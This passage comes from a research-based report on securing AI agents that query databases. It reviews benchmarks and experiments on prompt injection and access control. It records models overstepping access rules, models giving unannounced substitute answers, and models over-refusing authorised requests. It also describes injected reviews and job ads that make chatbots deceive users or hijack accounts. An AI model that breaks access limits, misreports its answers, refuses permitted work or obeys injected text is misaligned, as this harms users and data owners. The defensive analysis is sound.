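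An outside researcher reported this flaw eight days after the connector's first release in November 2024. Anthropic fixed the code in May 2025 and archived the project, but never published the fixed version as a package. In August the vulnerable package still had 21,000 downloads a week.

Two more failures became public on 4 September 2026, both caused by incomplete rules. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes gaps in the list of inputs that Amazon's PostgreSQL connector disallowed. A query could therefore change data despite the read-only setting. Version 1.1.7 fixes this. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) describes a flaw in Postgres MCP Pro, whose restricted mode did not check function names in one part of the query, so an attacker could read files on the server.

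AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it." For example, a 2024 flaw in Apache Superset, a program for exploring and charting data, could let a specially written data-changing statement pass as a read-only query and run. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-55633 Detail*, connections that used a read-only database user were not vulnerable. Superset's checker could still misclassify the statement on those connections, but the database engine would block the change because it checks the role's privileges against the query as the engine itself parses it for execution.

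A restricted role doesn't replace every part of a wrapper. In the connector that Datadog examined, a query could also change the settings of a shared connection and so block other users' queries. Table privileges would not have prevented this, so the fix discards the connection. AWS recommends using both a role and a checker, so that the role limits the damage from anything the checker misses.

### Restricting what the model can write

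A third kind of restriction acts while the model is writing. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) presents PCC-SQL, a system that prevents the model from outputting certain column names in certain places.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the usual formula for its probability is:

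```
p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
```

If a program sets zᵢ to minus infinity, p(i) becomes zero and the model can't output that token, whatever the prompt contains. Programmers already use this technique, constrained decoding, to make models produce valid SQL. PCC-SQL uses it to enforce an access policy.

The policy depends on how a query uses a column. The shop might let its manager see the average salary but not anyone's own salary, so a rule that simply allows or forbids the `salary` column is too blunt. Miyamoto and colleagues define four policies:

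| Policy for the column | In the output, grouping or sorting | In a condition that joins tables | In a condition that filters rows | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condition only | no | yes | yes | no |
| Aggregate only | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

The shop would label `salary` as aggregate only. Generation then proceeds as follows.

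1. Before each new token, a program called the state tracker scans the unfinished query. It works out the current clause, the tables in use and whether an aggregate function is open.
2. If a column name comes next, the program finds the columns whose policy permits this use. After `SELECT AVG(`, the list can include `salary`. After `SELECT` alone, it can't.
3. The program sets the scores of all other column names to minus infinity. Since a name may consist of several tokens, it allows only tokens that can still lead to a permitted name.
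4. The model chooses among the remaining tokens. If no column is permitted, the program discards the unfinished query and returns a refusal.

Let cols(q) be the set of all pairs (c, r) where query q puts column c to use r, and let P(c) be the policy for c. Every query that PCC-SQL returns then satisfies:

```
for all (c, r) in cols(q):  permitted(P(c), r)
```

The researchers tested the system on two standard collections of database questions, Spider (1,034 questions) and BIRD (1,534), to which they added policies by rule. For example, they marked columns with names like "email" or "password" as hidden, and columns that the reference queries used only inside aggregates as aggregate only. A third collection, with 19,624 questions, had only public and hidden columns.

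PCC-SQL ran on three open models from 2024, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers put the policy in the prompt and asked the model to comply (direct prompting). They also tried returning violations to the model for up to three new attempts, having the model verify its own query, and IterGen, a decoder that backs up after a violation. Here are the results on the Spider questions for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, with Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.5 for reference:

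| Method | Model | Queries that broke the policy | Permitted queries that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Qwen 7B | 30.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |
| Up to three retries | Qwen 7B | 0.4% | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-verification | Qwen 7B | 13.0% | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| IterGen | Qwen 7B | 2.3% | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 7B | 0% | 88.7% | 47.2% |
| Direct prompting | Opus 4.5 | 20.4% | 58.2% | 69.4% |
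| Up to three retries | Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 68.4% | 76.9% |

The first two percentages cover all questions, and the last covers only the 684 whose reference query the policy allowed.

PCC-SQL had no violations with any model on any of the three collections. The test for violations used the same table of permissions as the mask, so this result follows from the design and confirms that the program works as intended. PCC-SQL needed one pass and at most 10% more tokens than direct prompting. It gave fewer correct results than direct prompting with Qwen 7B, but more with the 32-billion-parameter model (48.2% against 33.8%), largely because that model refused most questions under direct prompting.

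The 88.7% includes questions that the policy did not allow as asked. For these, the researchers counted any permitted query that ran as a success. Returning an average salary instead of an individual one may be helpful, but the researchers did not check whether such substitutes were useful. On the harder BIRD questions, PCC-SQL with Qwen 7B produced a permitted, working query 78.0% of the time but a correct result for only 11.4% of the allowed questions.

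None of the tests involved prompt injection. The mask should still hold against it, because the mask depends on the policy and the unfinished query, and an instruction in a review can't change the policy or the permission table. But the state tracker is a small parser, so like any other checker, it has to parse queries the same way the engine does. PCC-SQL reduces the risk of a mismatch by refusing SQL features it doesn't cover, such as UNION and CASE. About 92% of the reference queries for Spider and BIRD use only features it covers.

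The decoder also needs the model's scores at every step. The researchers could not apply PCC-SQL to Claude, which they accessed through a commercial interface, so a company that uses a model this way would need the provider's cooperation. The mask covers only queries that the model writes through this decoder, so any other tool that gives the agent access to the database needs its own restriction.

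A query that obeys the policy can still reveal what the policy was meant to hide. If staff names are public and salaries can be read only in aggregate, the agent is allowed to ask for the average salary of everyone with a particular name. When only one employee has that name, the average is that person's salary. Miyamoto and colleagues treat such inferences, and those that combine the results of several queries, as a separate problem.

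## How reliably do models follow access rules given in a prompt?

PCC-SQL needs the model's scores at every step, and fixed queries need a programmer for each new kind of question, but a prompt rule needs neither. Whichever model the shop uses, it can add a sentence to the prompt telling its assistant never to read `staff_salaries`. Nothing forces the model to comply, so the shop needs test results to know how far it can rely on that sentence.

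Some tests check whether a model follows access rules when nobody is attacking it, for instance when an honest employee asks for something beyond their access rights. Others check whether it still follows the rules after reading text written to make it break them. A model can do well on honest requests and still fail under attack, so reliability in each situation needs its own evidence.

### A benchmark with roles and permissions

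*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on honest requests. Text-to-SQL means turning a question into a database query. Under role-based access control, an organisation grants rights to roles such as "sales analyst" and then assigns people to those roles.

The benchmark builds on Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which imitates enterprise work and includes requests to change data. None of them had access rules, so the researchers added some.

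1. A language model read each database's table definitions and worked out what kind of organisation would use it. It then proposed roles, their responsibilities and their permissions.
2. Automatic checks rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too lax. Four people with database expertise reviewed the rest, and at least three had to approve each set. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed at the first attempt and 16 after one more round, and the reviewers revised nine by hand.
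3. A program added two or three broad administrator roles to each database, with random gaps in their access.
4. The researchers paired every question with every role for its database, which gave 21,502 pairs across 53 databases.

A permission combines a table, a column and an operation, such as reading `amount` in `orders`. Let Π(r) be the set of permissions of role r, and Perm(Y) the set that the reference query Y needs. A parser extracts Perm(Y), and the right decision follows:

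```
allow   if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π(r)
deny    otherwise
```

If the shop's marketing role may read all of `orders` and nothing in `staff_salaries`, anyone with that role may ask for the best customer but not for the average salary.

The model receives the question, the table descriptions, the role and its permissions. It must return either SQL or a refusal, with six possible outcomes:

| | Right result | Wrong result | Refusal |
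|---|---|---|---|
| Request allowed and SQL within the policy | correct | wrong | over-refusal |
| Request forbidden, or SQL outside the policy | violation, correct | violation, wrong | proper refusal |

The "violation, correct" cell includes queries that ordinary benchmarks would count as successes, although a real database would reject them because the role lacks the rights. The two main measures are:

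```
violation rate      = (violation, correct + violation, wrong) / all requests
over-refusal rate   = over-refusals / all requests
```

### How often do models break the rules?

Fei and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2025. In each run they gave every question one randomly chosen role, and they averaged five runs. These are some of the violation rates:

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
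|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| *Share of role-question pairs to refuse* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small open model trained to write SQL, did about as badly as a model that never refuses. Yet with unrestricted access it answered 78.1% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 74.4% for GPT-5, so being good at writing queries evidently doesn't make a model follow an access policy.

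GPT-5 did far better, but its violation rates are percentages of all requests, including those it was right to answer. The owner of the forbidden data cares more about the share of forbidden requests that got through. Dividing those rates by the last row of the table puts this share at up to about 6% for Spider, 16% for BIRD and 23% for LiveSQLBench. The true shares may be a little lower, because a few violations come from answering an allowed question with a query that touches a forbidden column. Over-refusals were rarer, at 2.0%, 0.7% and 4.5% of all requests.

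However, many violations are not leaks. GPT-5-mini had about 194 violations per run on the 1,534 BIRD questions. In 69, the query used a real column that the role was not allowed to read, and a database with the same policy would have rejected it. In 126, the model should have refused but wrote a query using only permitted columns. The database would run such a query, and the user might get the answer to a different question without noticing.

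This second kind of error became more common when the researchers removed the forbidden columns from the table descriptions. GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, because it often built an answer from whatever columns it could see. It also tried to read real forbidden columns more often, 144 times per run, even though the prompt no longer listed them. Some weaker models improved. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1%. Leaving a column out of the prompt therefore doesn't protect it, and can make a good model less likely to refuse.

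### Are harder questions riskier?

Models violate access rules more often when questions are harder and when queries join more tables. On BIRD, GPT-5's violation rate was 9.4% for simple questions, 11.2% for moderate ones and 13.3% for challenging ones. Fei and colleagues suggest that on more demanding queries, models prioritize completing the query over following the access rules.

Violation rates rise with difficulty partly because harder questions need more columns, so a role is more likely to lack access to one of them and more requests should be refused. Three weak models that never refused anything had violation rates of about 61%, 68% and 81% at the three difficulty levels, which must be close to the shares of requests that were forbidden. Measured against those shares, GPT-5 failed to refuse about 15 to 17% of forbidden requests at every level, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse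 10 to 12%. Difficulty within BIRD therefore had little effect on how well these two models refused.

GPT-5's increase from Spider to BIRD to LiveSQLBench remains after this correction. The enterprise databases in LiveSQLBench have long table descriptions, which Fei and colleagues think may distract models from the policy. If so, a prompt rule that works in the shop's four-table database may work less well in a company database with hundreds of tables.

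### Why do models answer when they should refuse?

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Researchers call this a refusal cliff, because the tendency to refuse persists during the reasoning and drops off at the end. In one example, a user asked Snowflake-R1-7b to mark certain audit records as overdue, which the role did not permit. The model noted in its reasoning that this required changing data, but it returned a query that only read the records when it should have refused.

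Fei and colleagues found this pattern often, especially when the reasoning was long. They suggest it may occur because the model has a general tendency to complete tasks that outweighs refusal when it generates the answer, or because its training rewarded useful answers more than compliance.

The researchers trained two open models on Spider questions with roles attached, including examples of correct refusals. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, mostly learned to refuse more. Its violation rate on new Spider questions fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, but over-refusals rose from 0.5% to 19.9%, and the share of allowed questions it answered correctly fell from 68.7% to 49.5%. On LiveSQLBench, over-refusals made up 15.8% of all requests, or roughly two thirds of the allowed ones.

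Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably improve compliance either. On LiveSQLBench, Gemma 3 27B became somewhat more compliant, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder became less compliant, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested newer open models on the Spider and BIRD parts of the same benchmark in October 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had violation rates of 2.0% on Spider and 7.0% on BIRD, and MiniMax-M3 had 5.2% and 8.9%. They used every pair of role and question, so small differences from the earlier figures mean little.

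The larger DeepSeek model improved little on DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning, which had rates of 2.1% and 8.8%. It still answered almost one in ten of the forbidden BIRD requests. Small models have improved much more. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters, had rates of 5.7% and 12.6%, compared with 48.7% and 65.1% for Snowflake-R1-7b.

Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B for this task and developed the software around it over ten rounds. The software first applies conventional rules that match the question to columns and check those columns against the role's permissions. It uses the model when the rules can't decide. This reduced violations to 1.6%, and to 5.7% on BIRD, which the researchers kept out of the training.

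Neither study includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may well follow the rules more reliably. The better models already obey most of the time, but an access rule has to hold for every request. An agent that handles a thousand forbidden requests a month and refuses 99% of them still lets ten through.

### Can a second model check the first?

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to make models respect an access policy. It also extended Spider and BIRD, but gave every database the same four levels of access: everything, some tables, all tables with only some columns, and a small set of harmless data. The prompt contained the policy as PostgreSQL statements that grant privileges.

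In the first design, one model read the policy and the question and either wrote SQL or refused. In the second, one model wrote the SQL without seeing the policy, and another compared the SQL with the policy. In the third, the researchers trained a model on examples. They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision P (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall R (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused):

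```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

A perfect score is 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the first two designs scored as follows:

| Model that wrote the SQL | Spider, one model | Spider, with checker | BIRD, one model | BIRD, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
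| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

All the models are now small or old, but the comparison between designs is still useful. When a checker was used, the choice of model to write the SQL hardly mattered, because the checker made the decision. Replacing the usual checker, GPT-4o-mini, with Llama 3.1 lowered the score for SQL written by GPT-4o-mini on Spider from 0.88 to 0.68. Training worked well on familiar databases but poorly on others, as in the later benchmark. The trained Mistral 7B scored 0.93 on Spider and 0.66 on BIRD.

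Every design performed worse with long policies. With a checker, the score on BIRD fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that wrongly permitted requests rose from 5.5% to 33.0%, but their recall figure for the longest policies implies that only 2.6% of forbidden requests got through. It is therefore uncertain how much of the decline came from permitting forbidden requests and how much from refusing allowed ones.

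They also report that Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. If the application runs any SQL it finds in the output, the refusal has no effect.

A conventional program can compare a finished query with a list of permissions without a language model. Both research teams used such programs to work out the right decision for each request, and a database engine makes the same comparison whenever it checks privileges.

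### Does it help to tell the model who is asking?

In the tests so far, the request comes from the user, and the prompt states the user's rights. But an agent also reads documents, and some of them contain requests. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models from 2025 and 2026 handle requests from both sources. The tasks involved office tools such as files and email, but not SQL.

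The test has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact differs, such as whether the user may see a file or whether a verified colleague wrote a memo. The model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. It passes the pair only if it gets both right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

| Information in the prompt | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
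|---|---|---|---|
| Neither authors nor permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Verified authors and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |

The extra information more than doubled the refusals of unauthorised requests, but the models still failed to complete 37% of the authorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones.

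In 22% of a sample of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused on the grounds that the material was sensitive. Some other failures came from the test's five-turn limit or its simulated files, so the models are somewhat less reluctant than these figures suggest.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that contextual information can inform an access decision without granting authority. A label that the application attaches to a memo is evidence about the memo's author, but a claim inside the memo that its author has permission should be ignored, because anyone can write it. Siu and colleagues tested ten models by putting false labels and permissions inside documents. The models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed nine of 15 false permissions. These were simple forgeries, and attacks that adapt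 to the model may succeed more often.

### Do the rules hold under attack?

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how an attacker can act through a language model to carry out eight classic kinds of web attack, including SQL injection. The experiment covers server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. It doesn't involve SQL, but the situation resembles that of a database agent with too many privileges.

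The researchers built a music events website with an assistant that could fetch web addresses. The fetching tool had no restrictions, so it could also reach an internal interface for administrators. In four of the attacks, the attacker used the chat to try to find out which internal services were running, read user records, change data, or change data without seeing any response. In a fifth, the assistant read the attacker's text in a stored review while answering an innocent user.

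The researchers ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. They then added a prompt rule that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table shows how many attacks succeeded:

| Model | Chat attacks, no rule | Stored review, no rule | Stored review, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
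| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rule stopped every attack through the chat, on every model. Against the attack in the stored review, it protected GPT-oss but not Llama, where the attack succeeded more often than before the rule was added. The researchers had adapted the review to get around the rule, as a real attacker could, so the increase doesn't prove that the rule made Llama more vulnerable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that developers should treat prompt rules as a guardrail and not as the final security boundary.

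The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, and simple methods like those of Pedro and colleagues also failed against the newer models. But ten trials can't establish a low failure rate. If an attack works with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is:

```
(1 − p)¹⁰
```

An attack that works one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't rule it out. The trials also weren't independent, because they took place within a single conversation and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the same request was repeated.

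The researchers also did not try to improve their attacks against the models that resisted. David C, in his warning about prompt injection, cites 2025 work on adaptive attacks, where attackers study a defence and tailor the attack to it. A test with a fixed set of attacks can show only that a model resists those attacks, and an attacker needs to find just one that works.

In this experiment, a check inside the fetching tool could have blocked requests to the internal addresses, whatever the model wrote. For a database agent, the database role's privileges similarly block queries the role isn't allowed to run.

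### What are prompt rules good for?

Correctly set database privileges can protect forbidden data and still leave the user without an answer. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not the employees' departments. A model without information about this restriction writes a query that would answer the question, but the database rejects it. Some databases return masked values instead of an error, which makes the problem harder to notice.

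If the prompt includes the analyst's permissions, the model can refuse before it writes any SQL, explain which data the analyst may not see, and suggest a permitted question, such as revenue by product. The database's error message does none of this. The model should say clearly when it is offering a different question, because most of GPT-5-mini's violations were unannounced substitutions.

An agent can recover some of this help from the error message, which goes back to the model. In the PCC-SQL tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the policy in its prompt and a program that caught its mistakes. Letting it try again after a violation removed nearly all of its violations.

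Siu and colleagues estimated how much a prompt helps once a program blocks every unauthorised action. Unauthorised requests then always fail, so the prompt can only affect whether the model completes authorised ones. Including information about authors and permissions raised the average completion rate only from 61% to 63%, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was very cautious without it, the rate rose from 32% to 60%. A developer would have to test the particular model to know whether the longer prompt is worthwhile.

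Fei and colleagues say the database's own checks should remain deterministic and not be replaced by models. Their benchmark measures what those checks can't provide: whether the system refuses when it should, finds a permitted query when one exists, and avoids refusing people who are entitled to an answer.

When the database enforces access, mistakes in the prompt also do less harm. If the shop withdraws the marketing role's right to read `customers` without updating the prompt, the assistant will write queries that fail. If the shop grants a new right without updating the prompt, the assistant may refuse a legitimate question until someone corrects the text. Both mistakes inconvenience the staff without exposing a customer's address.

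## What do database privileges guarantee?

The database permissions that protect the shop's salaries follow a fifty-year-old design. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described how users of System R, a database system then under development at IBM, could share selected tables with selected colleagues. According to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, lecture slides from Purdue University, database systems in 2005 still used essentially the same mechanism. Its two commands, GRANT and REVOKE, still control access in PostgreSQL.

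### Granting and revoking rights

In System R, all rights over a table initially belonged only to the user who created it. The creator could grant other users the right to read, insert, update or delete rows, or to drop the whole table. The update right could cover only some columns. The creator could also grant a right "with grant option", which let the recipient pass it on.

PostgreSQL also restricts access by default. According to *Privileges*, only the owner or a superuser can do anything with most kinds of new object until someone grants privileges on it. *GRANT* lists eight privileges for tables. Four of them, SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, cover the ordinary operations on rows. The other four let a role empty a table (TRUNCATE), link other tables to it (REFERENCES), attach code that runs when it changes (TRIGGER), and do routine maintenance on it (MAINTAIN).

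Revoking a right is harder than granting one, because the recipient may have passed it on. Suppose the shop's owner lets a developer read `orders`, with grant option, and the developer grants the same right to `shop_agent`. If the owner revokes the developer's right, the agent should lose its right too. Griffiths and Wade defined revocation as returning the database to the state it would be in if the revoked grant had never happened.

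System R recorded the time of every grant. When someone revoked the developer's right, it found the earliest grantable copy that the developer still held from another source, and kept only the grants the developer had made after that time. For example, suppose the developer gave `shop_agent` the right at time 20. The agent keeps it if the accountant had also given the developer a grantable copy at time 15, but loses it if the accountant did so only at time 30. The same rule prevents two colleagues who granted each other a right from keeping it after the owner revokes it.

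### The check before a query runs

System R checked a user's rights when the user first tried an operation on a table within a transaction. If the user lacked the right, the operation did not run and the user received an error code. The system kept the result of this check until the transaction ended, so a revocation took effect only in the next transaction.

The rule is the comparison that Fei and colleagues made for their reference queries, applied to the query q that the model actually sends. With Perm(q) for the rights that q needs and Π(r) for those that role r holds:

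```
the engine executes q for r   only if   Perm(q) ⊆ Π(r)
```

Suppose the shop creates the role `shop_agent` and gives it one kind of right on two tables:

```
GRANT SELECT ON orders, reviews TO shop_agent;
```

The agent may then write queries like these:

| Query | Rights it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best-customer query from the first section | read `customer` and `amount` in `orders` | runs |
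| `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff_salaries` | read `salary` in `staff_salaries` | error: no right on this table |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ben'` | read `customer` in `orders`, delete from `orders` | error: no right to delete |

The DELETE statement fails because the role holds only one of the two rights it needs. For the same reason, a query that joins `orders` with `customers` to find Chloe's email address fails completely, even though the role can read one of the two tables.

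The set of queries that the engine will run for a role is:

```
Allowed(r) = { q : Perm(q) ⊆ Π(r) }
```

This definition doesn't depend on the model or the prompt. In the earlier notation, the agent's query is M(P + u), where u is the untrusted text. Whatever u contains, the query either belongs to Allowed(r) or fails. A hostile review can influence which of the allowed queries the model writes, but it can't add a query to Allowed(r). The shop therefore doesn't need to predict how attackers will write their reviews, and it can replace the model without retesting this property.

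A prepared statement gives a stricter guarantee than privileges do, because it fixes the structure of the query. Privileges limit only which data the query can use and what it can do with that data. But both guarantees cover inputs that nobody has tested.

They also cover repeated attempts, because the engine's check gives the same answer every time, as long as nobody changes the grants.

### Read-only roles, columns and views

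The read-only role `shop_agent` can read data but has no right to change it. Unlike some of the query checkers described earlier, it doesn't need a list of dangerous statements, because PostgreSQL's grants specify what a role may do. If the developer forgets to grant a privilege, the agent doesn't have it.

Privileges can also be narrower than a table. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that SELECT can cover specific columns. The shop might let its agent see customers' names but not their contact details or passwords:

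```
GRANT SELECT (customer) ON customers TO shop_agent;
```

The agent can now list the customers. If it selects every column, the query fails because the agent doesn't have the right to read the passwords.

In System R, only the update right could apply to single columns. To let others read only part of a table, users defined a view and granted access to it. Griffiths and Wade explain that the system has to evaluate a view with the rights of the person who defined it, because the recipient may have no access to the underlying table.

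A view can also contain summaries. The shop could give its agent the average salary without giving it the table:

```
CREATE VIEW average_salary AS
SELECT AVG(salary) AS average FROM staff_salaries;

GRANT SELECT ON average_salary TO shop_agent;
```

This is safer than the "aggregate only" policy in PCC-SQL, which let the agent ask for the average salary of everyone with a particular name. Here the view fixes the group, so the agent can't narrow it to one person. But one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, the average salary of each department, would still reveal the salary of anyone who was alone in a department.

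### A direct comparison with prompt rules

In 2023, Pedro and colleagues tested prompt rules and database permissions against the same attacks. They began with a job board whose chatbot was protected only by its prompt.

Three of the seven attacks used LangChain's standard prompt, which had no access restrictions. The attacker asked the chatbot to delete a table, change another person's record or copy out the table of users. For two more attacks, the researchers added rules to the prompt, one against changing data and one against reading other users' data, and the attacker typed messages to get around them. In the remaining two, the attacker placed text in a job advertisement. The text made the chatbot tell another user that there were no jobs, or change a victim's email address and hide the change. The attacker could then use the new address to take over the victim's account.

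The researchers ran each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5. Every attack succeeded in every run, except that the false answer about jobs worked in only 60% of runs on an agent. The attack on the email address needed an agent, because a chain runs only one query.

The prompt rules had some effect. A crude request to ignore the rule against changes failed, and one direct question about another user's email address led to a query that returned nothing. The attackers had to adapt their messages, but the adapted messages worked every time.

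Pedro and colleagues also tried six other models. Their preprint is inconsistent about GPT-4. In the text, the one attack that failed was reading another user's data. In the table of results, it was the attack on the email address, and the summary mentions no failure on GPT-4. The text probably contains a mistake. The exception is gone from the published version, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, where the attack on the email address worked on GPT-4 too. That version reports 20 runs per attack and the same success rates for GPT-3.5 as the preprint.

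It also adds a test of five open-source applications. Two security analysts each had up to three hours per application, and they succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of attack, application and model. The applications' code made some combinations impossible. One application blocked all statements that change data, and another ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out attacks that needed a second query.

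### Which attacks did privileges stop?

For the preprint, the researchers also added a chatbot to a bookstore application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. Without defences, all seven attacks worked there as well. They then tried four defences:

- **Privileges.** The chatbot connected under a role that could only read. The rest of the application used a second connection with full rights.
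- **Query rewriting.** A program changed each query so that it drew only on rows the current user was allowed to see.
- **Preloading.** The application put the user's own data in the prompt in advance, so the chatbot had no need to query them.
- **Screening.** A second language model looked for signs of an attack in the query results before the chatbot read them.

| Attack | Privileges | Query rewriting | Preloading | Screening |
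|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | stopped | | | |
| Change a record | stopped | | | |
| Copy out a table | | stopped | stopped | |
| Get around a rule against changes | stopped | | | |
| Get around a rule against reading others' data | | stopped | stopped | |
| Falsify an answer through stored text | | | | stopped |
| Change a record through stored text | stopped | | | stopped |
| *Average added time* | *negligible* | *1.87 ms* | *0.7 ms* | *about 0.4 s* |

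Four of the seven attacks have to change data, and the read-only role stopped all four. The other three only need to read data, which the role allowed. This result depends on the role the researchers chose. A role without access to the user table would have stopped the attacker from copying it, but the chatbot could then no longer have answered customers' questions about their own details.

Reading another user's data is harder to prevent. If Ana and Ben each ask for their own address, Perm(q) is the same for both queries because they require the same rights on the same columns. Table and column privileges can therefore allow both queries or neither. Allowing only one requires a rule about rows, such as row-level security. The falsified answer is even harder to prevent, because the chatbot reads only an advertisement that it is supposed to read.

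The preprint gives a different reason for these gaps, wrongly describing permissions as applying only to whole tables. System R could limit updates to particular columns in 1976, and PostgreSQL can limit reads in the same way.

The published version no longer includes privileges among its four tested defences, because developers set them in the database and not in a framework such as LangChain. It instead tests a program that allows only SELECT statements, which stopped the same four attacks. The two defences look equal because the test covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. The program still depends on its parser interpreting each query as the database engine does, and pgAdmin's assistant failed because its parser did not. The researchers still advise giving the model the lowest privileges it needs.

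In *Words Become SQL* (2025), an article for practitioners, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues observe that assistants often hold broad database credentials, so one bad query can do great damage. They conclude that controls outside the model, including limits on its privileges, remain necessary even if developers train models to resist attacks.

All the models in these tests are old, and some newer ones resist simple attacks, so a 100% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of how vulnerable an agent is in late 2026. The results for the read-only role still apply, because whatever queries a new model writes, the database engine will block a role that can only read from deleting a table.

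### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold?

The database engine applies its rule to a role. The rule limits the agent, as the shop intends, only if the agent has no way to reach the data except through that role.

Griffiths and Wade assumed that the system had identified each user correctly and that nobody had borrowed, forged or stolen another user's identity. For an agent, this means that it must not hold, or be able to find, the password of a more powerful role. The bookstore application kept a second connection with full rights. If its chatbot had also had a tool for reading the application's configuration files, and the password was in one of them, the read-only role would have offered little protection. An agent that can connect under several roles is limited only by all their rights together:

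```
Π(r₁) ∪ Π(r₂) ∪ … ∪ Π(rₙ)
```

Functions stored in the database can also widen what a role can do. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with its caller's rights, but its author can make it run with its owner's rights instead. By default, every role may call a new function. Suppose the shop's developer writes a function for the payroll page that runs with its owner's rights and returns an employee's salary. The agent can't read `staff_salaries` directly, but it can get the salary by calling the function in a SELECT query. Similarly, a read-only role can change data by calling a function that does so with its owner's rights. The view with the average salary also relies on its owner's rights, but the developer has decided exactly what it reveals.

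The grants must also be correct. A role's rights include those it inherits from groups and those granted to PUBLIC, meaning every user of the database. Someone who reads only the grants that name `shop_agent` may therefore miss some of its rights.

Ownership is another common gap. If an application creates tables and its agent uses the same role, the agent owns them. According to Crunchy Data, an owner can give up ordinary privileges on a table, for instance to make it read-only, but can always grant them back. A misled agent could therefore remove the restriction with one SQL statement. The agent needs a separate role that owns nothing and is not a superuser.

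Griffiths and Wade also did not try to protect against authorised users or programs that copy data to places where unauthorised people can read it. An agent that reads strangers' reviews is such a program. If the shop lets it read `orders` and post public replies to reviews, the agent may reveal Chloe's purchases in a reply. The engine would allow this because it checks each operation separately, and each is within the agent's rights.

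### Where database engines fell short

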